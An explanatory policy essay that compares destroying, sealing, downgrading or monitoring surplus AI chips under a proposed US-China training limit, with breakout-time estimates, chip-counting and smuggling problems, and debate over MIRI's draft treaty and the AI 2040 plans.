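# Destroying surplus AI chips, storing them under seal, or letting them run monitored work

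## Why an AI agreement would leave surplus chips, and what could be done with them

Companies train and run today's AI models on accelerators, or AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100. These processors are built to multiply matrices (large tables of numbers), which is most of the work. Some researchers want governments to agree to stop training more capable models for a time. The chips are an obvious thing to regulate because they are expensive and specialised, and a leading model takes thousands of them. Countries that signed such an agreement would immediately own far more accelerators than it let them use freely. They could destroy the surplus, lock it away, make it less capable, or leave it running under supervision. States have faced similar choices over warheads, weapons uranium and chemical agents, and what they did is the closest evidence for how each choice might turn out for chips.

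### What the chips do

Current AI models are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets or changes those weights. The chips run a batch of examples through the network, compare the outputs with the desired ones, calculate how a small change to each weight would reduce the error, and make the changes. They repeat this for a great many batches. Inference runs the finished model to produce an output, such as a chatbot's answer, without changing the weights.

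For a single chip, training a model and running one are nearly the same job. Both consist mostly of matrix multiplication, though training adds a second pass, backwards through the network, and needs more memory for intermediate results. An owner whose H100s run models for customers can therefore usually switch them to training by loading different software. An inference-only chip would be an exception, because its design makes it efficient at running models but impractical for training them. Training and running models differ more clearly in the traffic between chips. In a large training run, thousands of accelerators have to keep exchanging their weight changes, whereas a small group of chips can process a user's question without contacting the rest.

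Computation is measured in FLOP, and one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, while FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers. Since accelerators differ a lot in speed, proposals count them in H100-equivalents. A chip with twice the H100's computing power counts as two. This measure is crude because training also depends on memory and the links between chips.

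### From a training limit to a surplus

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants to halt work toward superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks), has published a full draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the size of training runs.

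| Size of training run | Rule in MIRI's draft | Time needed on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval | Up to 7.3 days |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report of code and data, plus written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site | 7.3 days to 2 years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | More than 2 years |

The times assume 8-bit arithmetic and chips running at half their maximum speed. The agreement sets a lower cap, 10²³ FLOP, on further training of any model that predates it, because many such models are already public and the drafters want to stop anyone from improving them much.

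These ceilings are deliberately low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3×10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the limit, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues set the limit below the frontier because nobody can predict what scale of training will produce a dangerous model, and because improving algorithms let developers train more capable models with the same number of FLOP.

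On the same assumptions, about 390 H100s could complete the largest training run the draft allows in thirty days. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could do some 250 of those runs at once. Hardware on that scale exists largely for inference or for work the agreement would forbid. The limit restricts training but leaves the capacity for it in place, so if the owner switched all the chips to inference, they could still be switched back to training.

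A cap on training would also be hard to police if a country could hide a data centre, so the draft limits hardware as well. Any group of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s must be in a facility that its government has declared and that other parties can monitor. Chips count as a group if they share a location, have servers linked at more than 25 gigabits per second, or work together on one task. Three ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in one building would exceed that limit.

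The limit of 16 H100s is a compromise, since a lower one would be safer but harder to enforce. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any private person would exceed the limit by accident, and the chips would need two years to reach the banned threshold. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

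Parties would have 120 days after the agreement enters into force to locate their larger clusters, list them and consolidate them in declared facilities. Each would hand over a register of chip types, quantities, locations and, where possible, serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. Large data centres could stay where they are and keep their private owners. Smaller clusters might have to move into bigger buildings, and their owners would then use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. The 120-day deadline may still be optimistic, since the drafters note that some receiving sites might need new capacity first.

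Surplus chips are the accelerators a party holds beyond what an agreement lets it use freely. Under MIRI's draft, that means the vast majority of all AI chips, even though most of them would keep working. A different agreement could leave a smaller surplus.

The amount of surplus would also change over time. The draft lets factories go on making accelerators under supervision, with an optional cap on yearly output, so new chips would keep adding to the declared stock. Scher and colleagues also cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a cluster that was harmless in the first year could be a concern in the third, and the limit of 16 would have to come down. Such progress is one of their reasons for restricting AI research as well as hardware.

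### Four things to do with the surplus

Destroying surplus chips is meant to prevent large-scale training by making sure that nobody has the hardware. Under monitored use, the hardware still exists, and the monitoring is meant to ensure that nobody misuses it. Storage and downgrading fall somewhere between these two approaches.

Destroying chips means breaking them beyond repair or reuse. In the simplest deal, the United States and China would each destroy an agreed fraction of their accelerators once AI reached some level of capability. MIRI's draft does not require destruction, but if a party chose to scrap chips, they would count as functional until their destruction was certified.

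Sealed storage keeps chips powered off in a declared place, under seals and surveillance that reveal any removal. MIRI's draft includes a similar measure as a fallback. If inspectors cannot be sure enough about what a facility is running, its owner must switch the chips off, and inspectors or approved instruments must continually confirm that they stay off.

Downgrading reduces what an existing chip or cluster can do. One way to do this is to slow the links between chips. With the algorithms of 2025, training needs far more bandwidth between chips than inference does, so a cluster with slower links can still serve users but struggles to train a large model. MIRI's draft would let its technical body restrict link speed, calculation speed and numerical precision. Another proposal, the hardwired pause, would use inference-only chips as replacements.

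Monitored use lets chips run approved work, mainly inference, while the other parties check what they run. This is the main choice in MIRI's draft. On-site inspectors would have cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and they could rerun some declared workloads to see whether the results match. AI 2040 Plan A, a related proposal, relies on keeping chips that a rival can disable or destroy.

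What monitors must check depends on which models exist. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the option of restraining AI, starts from MIRI's draft and would permit inference on existing models on the grounds that they are not catastrophically dangerous. Inspectors would then mainly have to tell training from inference. If someone created a catastrophically dangerous model, inspectors would also have to detect forbidden uses, such as weapons development or AI research, or confirm that the chips run only approved models. Scher and colleagues think checking what inference is used for is much harder than checking for new training, and warn that it may become impossible if capabilities advance far enough before an agreement starts.

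A country could mix these options, destroying some chips and running others under supervision. MIRI's draft contains a version of all four options. Most of the disagreement is over what share of the chips each option should cover and which option should be the default.

### Four tests

Breakout is a party's return, open or secret, to an activity that an agreement forbids. Breakout time is how long the party then takes to reach the forbidden result, here a completed banned training run. A longer breakout time is better because it gives the other parties more time to notice and react. A party that has kept its chips plugged in and networked is better placed to cheat than one that would first have to make or buy new ones. Scher and colleagues accept that destroying chips would lengthen breakout time, but they prefer monitored use because they think states can track chips and verify their use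 well enough that the extra time is not clearly worth the loss of the chips. A reader who doubts that verification would work that well has little reason to agree.

Verifiability is how sure the other parties can be that a country has done what it promised. A country could break its promise in two ways. It might declare fewer chips than it owns, which undermines every option equally, because inspectors can't destroy, seal or monitor chips they don't know about. It might also misuse the chips it has declared, and the options differ in how much checking is needed to prevent this. Inspectors need to watch a chip's destruction only once, while stored chips need guarding for as long as the agreement lasts. Working chips need the most attention, because their owner can change what they do from one hour to the next.

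The economic cost includes the hardware and the work it would have done. At the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 per H100, the chips for a 100,000-chip data centre cost about $3 billion, excluding the building and power supply. Idle chips also lose value quickly because they typically have a useful life of only a few years.

The options also differ in how easily a party can undo them. Arms-control specialists speak of irreversibility, the degree to which undoing a disarmament step takes time, money and visible effort. If the agreement succeeds, and researchers become confident that they can build more capable systems safely, governments may want their computing capacity back. If it collapses, a country that destroyed its chips may face a rival that hid some. Both cases seem to favour options that are easy to reverse, but a step that a country can quickly undo with permission is usually one it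 can quickly undo without permission, so these options tend to shorten breakout time. The length of the agreement matters too, because MIRI's draft might have to last for decades, and a chip that spent twenty years under seal would be of little use by the end.

### Where things stood in late 2026

In early December 2026 there was no public sign of an agreement between the United States and China to limit accelerators. Pressure for some kind of restraint had been building. Tens of thousands of researchers, public figures and others had signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus on its safety. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned about losing control of the technology and urged researchers to leave their default path, and a member of Congress responded with a call for an urgent pause,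 as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.)

In September, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). An emergency mechanism for serious incidents was still not operational in mid-November, VOA (2026) reported. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement from the talks contained that understanding, VOA noted, and neither government explained how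 anyone would monitor it. The existing chip limits were American export controls on China. Washington tightened them three days before the meeting with new rules on remote access to advanced chips, and Beijing objected, according to the state newspaper Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

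## How long a return to banned training would take

Breakout time is a term from nuclear policy, where it usually means the time a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. For AI chips, it ends when a banned training run is complete. In the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, American negotiators wanted a breakout time of at least a year, up from an estimated two or three months. They achieved this partly by having Iran put many of its centrifuges into storage.

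How long a country with chips would need depends on which banned training run it attempts. MIRI's ban starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, and a million H100s working at a realistic speed would pass that in about 42 minutes. But dozens of models that size already exist, so a country seems to have little reason to break a treaty to train another. A more plausible target is 5×10²⁶ FLOP, 500 times MIRI's ceiling and close to the size of the largest known runs at the end of 2025.

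### The steps of a breakout

A country that breaks out has to get control of enough chips, supply them with power, cooling and network links, and then do the training.

If the chips are running approved work, their owner already controls them. The government may have to give a company an order, and someone has to load the training software and perhaps defeat the monitoring equipment. Stored chips are behind seals that are easy to break but hard to break unnoticed. A country that has destroyed its chips has to make or buy new ones.

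Finding enough power could delay a return to training. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and a data centre typically needs about twice the combined power of its chips, according to *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research organisation Epoch AI. A million H100s would therefore need about 1.4 gigawatts, more than a typical nuclear reactor produces. Newer chips need less for the same computing power. If the chips are still in their racks and the grid connection is intact, the power is available at once. If the owner has sold the building or another customer has taken the electricity, the country may need a new site. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, and that the fastest plan for a gigawatt site allows twelve. Refilling an empty but working site should be quicker than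 building one from scratch.

Training is also easiest if all the chips are in one place. Epoch AI found that the largest single site had about 300,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 and that the record has been doubling every seven months. If that continued, the largest site passed a million around the middle of 2026. Not every country has a site that large. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If China resumed banned training, it might have to link many sites or use a smaller cluster.

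### A worked example

The training step is the easiest to calculate:

training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation)

A country with one million H100-equivalents, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, would perform 4×10²⁰ FLOP per second at 40 percent utilisation (the share of a chip's maximum speed that it reaches in a real run). A run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP would then take 1.25 million seconds, or about 14.5 days. With 100,000 chips, it would take about 145 days.

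A million chips is a realistic number. Epoch AI estimated that Chinese companies had about 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and computing resources abroad, according to a press report that the chip newsletter *Weekly* quoted.

The assumption about speed is cautious. It is roughly what an H100 achieves on 16-bit numbers. The chip performs 8-bit operations about twice as fast, and Epoch AI, which counts H100-equivalents by 8-bit operations, says major laboratories now use 8-bit numbers widely in training. Under the assumptions in MIRI's draft (8-bit arithmetic at half the maximum speed), the million chips would finish in under six days. A first attempt after years without a large run could easily be slower than assumed, because of crashes, faulty cables and engineers who are out of practice.

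### If the chips are gone but the factories are not

Now suppose the parties destroyed every chip, and factories then began delivering 100,000 H100-equivalents a month to the country that is breaking out. Each chip joins the run when it arrives. After *t* months the country has 100,000*t* chips, which have worked for *t*/2 months on average, so they have done 50,000*t*² chip-months of work. The run needs one million chips for 14.5 days, or about 475,000 chip-months, so *t* ≈ 3.1 months. Destroying the chips therefore makes this step take about six times as long as it would with a million chips on hand.

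That delivery rate is far too low for the world as a whole. According to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, Google 976,000, AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and Huawei 132,000, for a total of about 1.5 million a month. Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If that growth continued, output would be roughly 3 million a month in the third quarter of 2026. This is an extrapolation, but Epoch AI also estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU accelerators, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in that quarter alone.

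At 3 million chips a month, the run would finish 17 days after deliveries began. That is less than three days longer than if the country had kept a million chips running. The result isn't very sensitive to errors in the production estimate, because the time is inversely proportional to the square root of the production rate. If true output were a third lower, the run would take about 21 days.

No single country could count on all of that output, though. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's advanced AI processors, and a country in open breach of a treaty might not receive its orders. At Huawei's rate in late 2025, about 44,000 H100-equivalents a month, the run would take around 4.6 months. The illustrative figure of 100,000 is therefore about a thirtieth of world output, but more than twice what Huawei, China's main producer, was making in late 2025.

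Either way, destroying chips while leaving the factories open delays a return to banned training by a few months at most. A longer delay would require guarding the factories' output closely or shutting them down, and then the time to restart a closed factory matters. There is much less evidence about restart times. An advanced wafer (the silicon disc from which chips are cut) spends around three months in production, so even a perfect restart would deliver no chips during that time. Before production began, engineers would have to recalibrate the machines, and the owner would have to find staff and suppliers again. Six months to a year from the order to restart to the first deliveries seems a reasonable guess for a well-maintained factory. If the machines are gone, it would probably take years.

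Advanced packaging, which joins processors to their memory, and production of the high-bandwidth memory itself might be slower steps than making the processors. They were the bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A country with a hidden stock of processors would still need both, which gives inspectors more than one place to intervene.

### The options side by side

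The table shows how long the same run would take on a million H100-equivalents under each option. The middle column is judgement, since nobody has tried to restart a sealed AI data centre as fast as possible. The training column is calculated from the assumptions above. For destroyed chips, it also includes the wait for new chips to be delivered. The lower figure is based on world output in 2026, and the higher one on Huawei's output in late 2025.

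| State of the chips | Before training can start (judged) | Training run (calculated) | Total (part judged) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running approved work | 1 to 3 days | 14.5 days | Under 3 weeks |
| Downgraded with slower links that the owner can restore | 1 to 4 weeks | 14.5 days | 3 to 6 weeks |
| Downgraded with slower links that the owner cannot restore | 1 to 3 days | 145 days, if utilisation falls to 4 percent | About 5 months |
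| Sealed in their racks | 1 to 4 weeks | 14.5 days | 3 to 6 weeks |
| Sealed in a warehouse | 1 to 4 months | 14.5 days | 1.5 to 4.5 months |
| Destroyed, factories open | 2 to 4 weeks | 17 to 141 days | 1 to 5.5 months |
| Destroyed, factories closed | 6.5 to 13 months | 17 to 141 days | 7 to 18 months |

The fall to 4 percent utilisation is an assumption about the effect of slow links, and a clever engineer might reduce that effect. In the table, destroying the chips and closing the factories gives the longest delay, which surprised me least. It matters more that some of the other rows show similar delays. Sealing chips in a warehouse might delay a breakout about as long as destroying them with the factories open, and where the chips are stored may matter more than the quality of the seal.

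### How much time the other parties need

A breakout time is long enough if the other parties can detect the breakout and respond before the run is finished. Detection might be fast. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes tests in which a power meter outside the chips caught most hidden training runs within a day. But the other parties also need time to respond after an alarm. A 1989 American assessment of how to verify the START treaty on nuclear arms treated collecting information, judging whether the cheating mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time as separate tasks.

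Suppose inspectors need a day to notice something and a week to rule out innocent explanations, and their governments then need a month to agree on a response and carry it out. The response would be complete after 38 days, about three weeks after a country with running chips had finished its training run. The timing would be close if the chips had been sealed in their racks, and governments would usually have enough time if the chips had been in a warehouse. If governments had agreed on the response in advance and could carry it out within a few days, they would have enough time even if the chips had been running.

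The time available to detect cheating also changes while an agreement is in force. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that have both paused, one of them six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumes, it advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. The learning slows as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months rather than six to catch up with a halted leader. But both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, which speeds up the follower's research. If it waits a year before cheating, it needs only 8.6 months to catch up, and after two years only 5.7. A rule that the leader must detect cheating within a year would therefore be safe when the pause begins, but a year later the follower could catch up before the leader had to detect it.

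Gan then asks when both countries would still choose to comply. The less time there is to respond, the more monitoring they need to make cheating unattractive, and at some point the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them. In his example, that happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. These dates depend on invented values for what each government gains and loses, and Gan says he has no evidence for some of them. He also assumes that computing power doubles every six months, whereas Epoch AI's nine-month doubling time for new capacity suggests slower growth. The general result, that cooperation becomes harder to sustain as response time shrinks, is more convincing than the dates. An agreement that stopped the growth of computing power would also keep that growth from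 shortening the response time.

A country might also leave the agreement openly. Scher and colleagues would require it to give 12 months' notice and remove its large chip clusters under supervision during that time. If it complied, it would leave in the same position as a country that had destroyed its chips. Finke recommends only four months' notice, based on how quickly a country outside the agreement could build a data centre. Notice gives other countries extra time only if the departing country respects it, and a country planning a secret training run would have no reason to give notice.

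### What better algorithms do to these times

All the calculations so far assume that the run needs 5×10²⁶ FLOP, but better algorithms would lower that number. MIRI's draft cites a threefold reduction per year, which is at the low end of the estimates. *The Closing Window* gives a range that goes up to 60-fold. The next table shows how long it would take to train a model as capable as the one in the example.

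| Training step | No progress | 1 year at 3× | 3 years at 3× | 1 year at 60× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One million chips, running, unsealed or with restored links | 14.5 days | 4.8 days | 13 hours | 6 hours |
| One million chips at 4 percent utilisation | 145 days | 48 days | 5.4 days | 2.4 days |
| Destroyed, with new chips arriving at the 2026 world rate | 17 days | 10 days | 3.3 days | 2.2 days |
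| Destroyed, with new chips arriving at Huawei's rate | 141 days | 82 days | 27 days | 18 days |

The times for destroyed chips fall more slowly because they are proportional to the square root of the work. A country waiting for deliveries needs a third of the time to do a ninth of the work, because it has received fewer chips by the time it finishes. The shortest times are probably underestimates, because a small training run is hard to spread efficiently over a million chips.

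Better algorithms don't speed up physical steps such as moving servers out of a warehouse or restarting a factory, so those delays make up a growing share of the total time. After three years of progress at the lowest rate, a country with running chips could finish in a few days, most of it preparation, while a country with closed factories would still need more than half a year. Downgrading loses much of its value, because three years of progress at 3× a year more than offsets a tenfold slowdown.

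The estimates of how fast algorithms improve may not hold under an agreement, because they come from years when companies spent heavily on research and had ever more chips for experiments. Limits on research like those in MIRI's draft should slow progress, if governments can enforce them. *The Closing Window* suggests that governments could track researchers and interview them regularly, but warns that states may refuse to open classified programmes to inspectors. A sudden breakthrough could also invalidate the figures in the table, although a commenter in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* argues that radical new designs that work with far less computing power than frontier systems have been rare.

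### The dry tinder argument

A ban on using better techniques does not stop people from knowing them. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson argues that this could make a broken agreement more dangerous than no agreement. He is criticizing AI 2040 Plan A, which would pause software progress from around 2030 while the stock of chips continued to grow. Companies could still research new algorithms but would have to publish them, and an international consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use. A country that defected could apply all the banned techniques almost at once, on far more chips than existed when the pause began.

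The tables above illustrate the effect. If three years of research at 3× a year had piled up unused, a defector with a million running chips could use all of it on the day it defected, cutting its training time from 14.5 days to 13 hours.

Davidson is more worried about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research and each improved system speeds up the next. Under Plan A, computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the plan, estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year without the extra chips might take two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033 (about 25 times faster), or less than a day if it collapsed in 2040 (about 600 times faster). More companies and countries would also have enough chips to start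 one, and each might be tempted to move first for fear that another would.

The 600-fold figure is probably too high, because research needs more than computing power and some of it can't be hurried. If an experiment takes a week, extra chips let researchers run more experiments at once, but they still have to wait a week before building on the results. Compressing a year into a day would mean avoiding nearly every such delay on the first attempt. Even a much smaller speed-up would be a problem if governments needed a month to respond.

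Supporters of Plan A rely on catching a defector early. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says the plan's monitoring is supposed to assure the United States that at least 98.5 percent of China's chips are in sites it can audit, and to give China the same assurance about American chips. It estimates that the necessary technology is one to two years away. If either side cheated, the other could then destroy its data centres. Davidson doubts that detection would be reliable enough, particularly if a defector could set millions of expert-level AI systems to look for weaknesses in the monitoring. He also points out that a delay of a few days might be fatal.

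A different reply applies to any agreement that keeps chips running. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that stability depends on how much a defector gains by moving first. Keeping chips under verification makes it easier to defect suddenly but harder to build a large lead, because the other side still has its own chips and can start training too. If everyone had destroyed their chips, a country that secretly rebuilt would face rivals that had none. This is a good argument about who would win a race, but it is less reassuring to those who fear the race itself, such as Davidson, who wants to avoid two countries restarting at full speed.

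How much a stockpile of chips matters also depends on how dangerous AI development would have been without an agreement. Davidson accepts that if an intelligence explosion were already 99 percent likely to kill everyone, making it a hundred times faster could hardly make things worse. But if the risk were 10 percent and a shortage of computing power would have prevented an explosion, stockpiling chips could make things much worse.

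Davidson's alternative is to stop building chips and factories and let software improve slowly. This has drawbacks, because larger models that reason in readable text may be safer than smaller models that reason in a form people cannot read, and software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does. He is unsure which approach is safer but leans toward starting with software, because governments could build more chips later but would be very reluctant to destroy a surplus.

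## What destroying chips achieves and what it leaves in place

Davidson expects governments to be very reluctant to destroy chips they already have. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks the United States and China could still fairly easily enforce a deal in which each country destroys a fraction of its chips once AI reaches some level of capability. He was responding to claims that deals between the two countries to slow AI would be hard to enforce or verify. He also refers readers to "Cull the GPUs", a post by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project.

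### The argument for destruction

AI progress depends on large numbers of accelerators, so destroying some of them should slow it. Inspectors need to confirm a chip's destruction only once, but they would have to keep checking approved work for as long as it ran. Two governments that distrust each other and have no monitoring system ready could therefore carry out a destruction deal sooner than a deal allowing approved work.

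Greenblatt thinks a comprehensive agreement would probably be better than a deal to destroy chips if the parties ran it well, because the chips could go on doing safety research or ordinary commercial work. But he argues that inspectors would find it harder to confirm that those chips weren't advancing AI's capabilities.

Destroying chips reduces the need for inspections only for those chips, though. In the simplest version of the deal, each country can use the rest for anything, including training. A country that cut its stock from a million H100-equivalents to 100,000 could still complete the example run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP in 145 days. If better algorithms kept reducing the necessary computation by a factor of three each year, they would make up for a tenfold cut in chips after about 2.1 years and a hundredfold cut after 4.2 years. Algorithmic progress might be slower, since researchers would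 have fewer chips for experiments, but new chip production would shorten the delay. To enforce a ban on large training runs, the parties would have to destroy nearly all their chips or do the monitoring that destruction was supposed to make unnecessary.

The trigger could also be hard to apply, because the governments would have to agree on a test of capability and companies would have to submit their unreleased models to it. A country that expected to gain from a few more months of training would have a reason to dispute the result.

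### Counting the chips

The deal works only if each side knows roughly how many chips the other side's developers control. Greenblatt thinks intelligence agencies could probably estimate this to within 5 percent, which he considers good enough for a minimal version of the deal. He doesn't expect countries to actively hide chips until quite late, so normal business records should exist. During negotiations, governments could improve the estimates by proving to each other how many chips they have.

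Missing some chips in the count matters more when a deal destroys a larger share of them. One commenter on the proposal imagined a deal to destroy 90 percent of a rival's chips when 5 percent of them had never been counted. The rival would keep the 10 percent it was allowed plus the uncounted 5 percent, leaving it with 15 percent of its original stock, which is 50 percent more than intended.

| Agreed cut | Share meant to survive | Share that survives if 5 percent was never counted | Compared with the intended share |
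|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 50 percent | 55 percent | 1.1 times |
| 90 percent | 10 percent | 15 percent | 1.5 times |
| 99 percent | 1 percent | 6 percent | 6 times |

Public estimates differ by far more than 5 percent. The research firm SemiAnalysis and the news agency Bloomberg published figures for Huawei's 2025 chip production that differ by 50 percent. The same commenter doubts that either country's intelligence services will do better than independent researchers in the next few years. Governments could perhaps establish the true numbers if they wanted to. But China might reasonably distrust American manufacturers' production records, the United States might distrust Chinese ones, and a crisis would leave little time to settle these doubts.

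Smuggling makes the count even harder. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90 percent confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000, and much smuggling presumably goes unnoticed. Export controls have already given some buyers a reason to hide their chips, so Greenblatt's expectation that concealment will come late is partly wrong.

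Suppose China had the 1.16 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted outside the smuggling trade, plus the median estimate of 660,000 smuggled ones. A 90 percent cut should leave it with 182,000. If it declared only the legal chips, it would keep 116,000 of those and all the smuggled ones, for a total of 776,000. These could complete the example run in 19 days, instead of the 80 days that 182,000 would take. This worst case assumes that American intelligence finds none of the smuggled chips. Many of them are probably in data centres large enough to attract attention, and Nvidia's records should help to show how many are missing, but not where they are.

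China would have a harder time counting American chips than the United States would have counting Chinese ones, because the United States has more. If one country has ten million chips and the other has one million, and both agree to destroy 90 percent, the ratio between them stays the same, which makes equal percentages look fair. But if each hides 5 percent of its original stock, the smaller country has 50,000 hidden chips and the larger has 500,000, five times the 100,000 that the smaller country may legally keep. The smaller country therefore has more to fear from the same percentage error, and may insist on stricter inspections than the larger one wants to accept.

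MIRI's treaty commentary, on the website of the book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, considers a staged schedule for declaring chips. Countries would declare and centralise data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents within ten days, and those with more than 10,000 in the following thirty days. This would give inspectors time to build capacity, but the commentary warns that it might also give states more opportunities to hide chips.

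Even a correct register could become wrong later, because accelerators break in ordinary use and an owner could claim that diverted chips had broken. If the owner of a million chips could write off 5 percent of the remainder each year without proof, about 226,000 would have left the register after five years, and nobody could be sure that all of them were really broken. MIRI's draft therefore counts surplus and broken chips as working until their destruction is certified. Until then, the owner has to keep each broken chip and account for it, so the burden of proving that a chip is gone falls on the owner. The rule doesn't help with chips that were never registered.

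### What survives

Destroying chips leaves in place the other things a country needs to build advanced AI, such as model weights, algorithms and tacit knowledge of training. In testimony to a US commission on China, Lohn (2026) lists all three, along with chips, as things that China may want to steal.

A trained model's weights can be copied as a file. A model with 700 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 700 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. The largest cluster that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored, sixteen H100s, has 1,280 gigabytes of memory, which is enough to hold and run such a model. Models trained before the deal would therefore remain usable even if the parties destroyed 99 percent of their chips. The destruction would mainly limit how many copies could run at once, and so how many people could use them. This is a good reason to act before a model that could cause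 a catastrophe exists, because afterwards anyone with a copy and a few servers could still run it.

Algorithms are even harder to get rid of, because researchers have published many of them and remember the rest. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, reduced the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2. Another algorithmic advance that large would cancel most of the effect of destroying 90 percent of the chips.

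Destroying chips would also leave in place the people who could have such an idea. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the same website as the treaty commentary, estimates from the staff of the leading companies that hundreds or low thousands of people have the necessary skills, but says that conservative estimates could be much higher. It suggests paying these researchers to do other work, as the United States did with former Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s. Their practical skills would probably fade over a long pause, but would hardly fade in two or three years.

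How long the effect of destroying chips lasts depends mostly on the factories. As the earlier calculation showed, destroying chips while leaving the factories open delays banned training by a few months at most, and closing the factories might extend that to between 7 and 18 months. Removing the factories' machines would delay it much longer. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the circuits onto silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and each weighs 200 tons and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. According to the same article, even a technologically advanced country would probably need more than a decade to replicate the whole supply chain. Scher and colleagues likewise say that a country might need a decade or more if the parties decommissioned both the chips and the supply chain.

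Those figures are rough judgements, and they may be too high for the countries that have the industry now. EUV lithography took decades to develop partly because nobody knew whether it would work. Engineers who rebuilt it would know that it does, and some of them would have built it before. A country that has never made such machines would have a much harder time. Dismantling the supply chain might therefore favour its present owners in any later race, and China would surely notice this.

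### Plan S and the hidden project

The idea of dismantling the supply chain came up in the discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. The project recommends Plan A, but the document also contains a shorter scenario called Plan S, in which governments shut down AI development for decades. The project considers Plan S a serious proposal that might be better than Plan A. The main weakness of Plan S is that the shutdown agreement may eventually break down, which would restart the AI race.

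To get around this, a commenter proposed that the United States, its allies and China destroy a large share of existing GPUs (the type of accelerator that Nvidia makes), the chip factories, the EUV machines and the equipment for building those machines. They would also disperse the teams that know how to use them. If the agreement then failed, the commenter expects countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild and train advanced AI again, which would give governments time to revive the agreement. The commenter also thinks governments would be better at controlling machines than research.

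Kokotajlo called this a variant of Plan S and thought it plausibly as good as Plan A or better, though he was unsure. He worried about a secret project with about 100,000 GPUs. Under Plan A, which lets the world's stock of chips keep growing, that many GPUs wouldn't give the project much of an advantage. At the 2026 production rate estimated earlier, the world's factories make about 100,000 H100-equivalents in a day. If everyone else had given up their chips, the same 100,000 might be the most powerful cluster in the world. Kokotajlo imagined a 2040 in which negotiations over a safe restart are making no progress. The secret project has made its algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient since 2030 and is a few years from fully automating AI research.

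The commenter replied that GPUs mostly break after about five years of use and that a hidden project would have nowhere to get new ones. This would seriously hinder the project but might not stop it. If it started with 100,000 chips and a fifth of the remaining chips failed each year, it would have about 33,000 after five years and 11,000 after ten. Those 11,000 would do roughly the work of the original 100,000 with algorithms ten times as efficient, and the work of about a million with algorithms a hundred times as efficient. The project could also keep some chips switched off as spares. Chip failures would therefore stop it only if its research went slowly, which it might, because researchers with few chips can't run many experiments.

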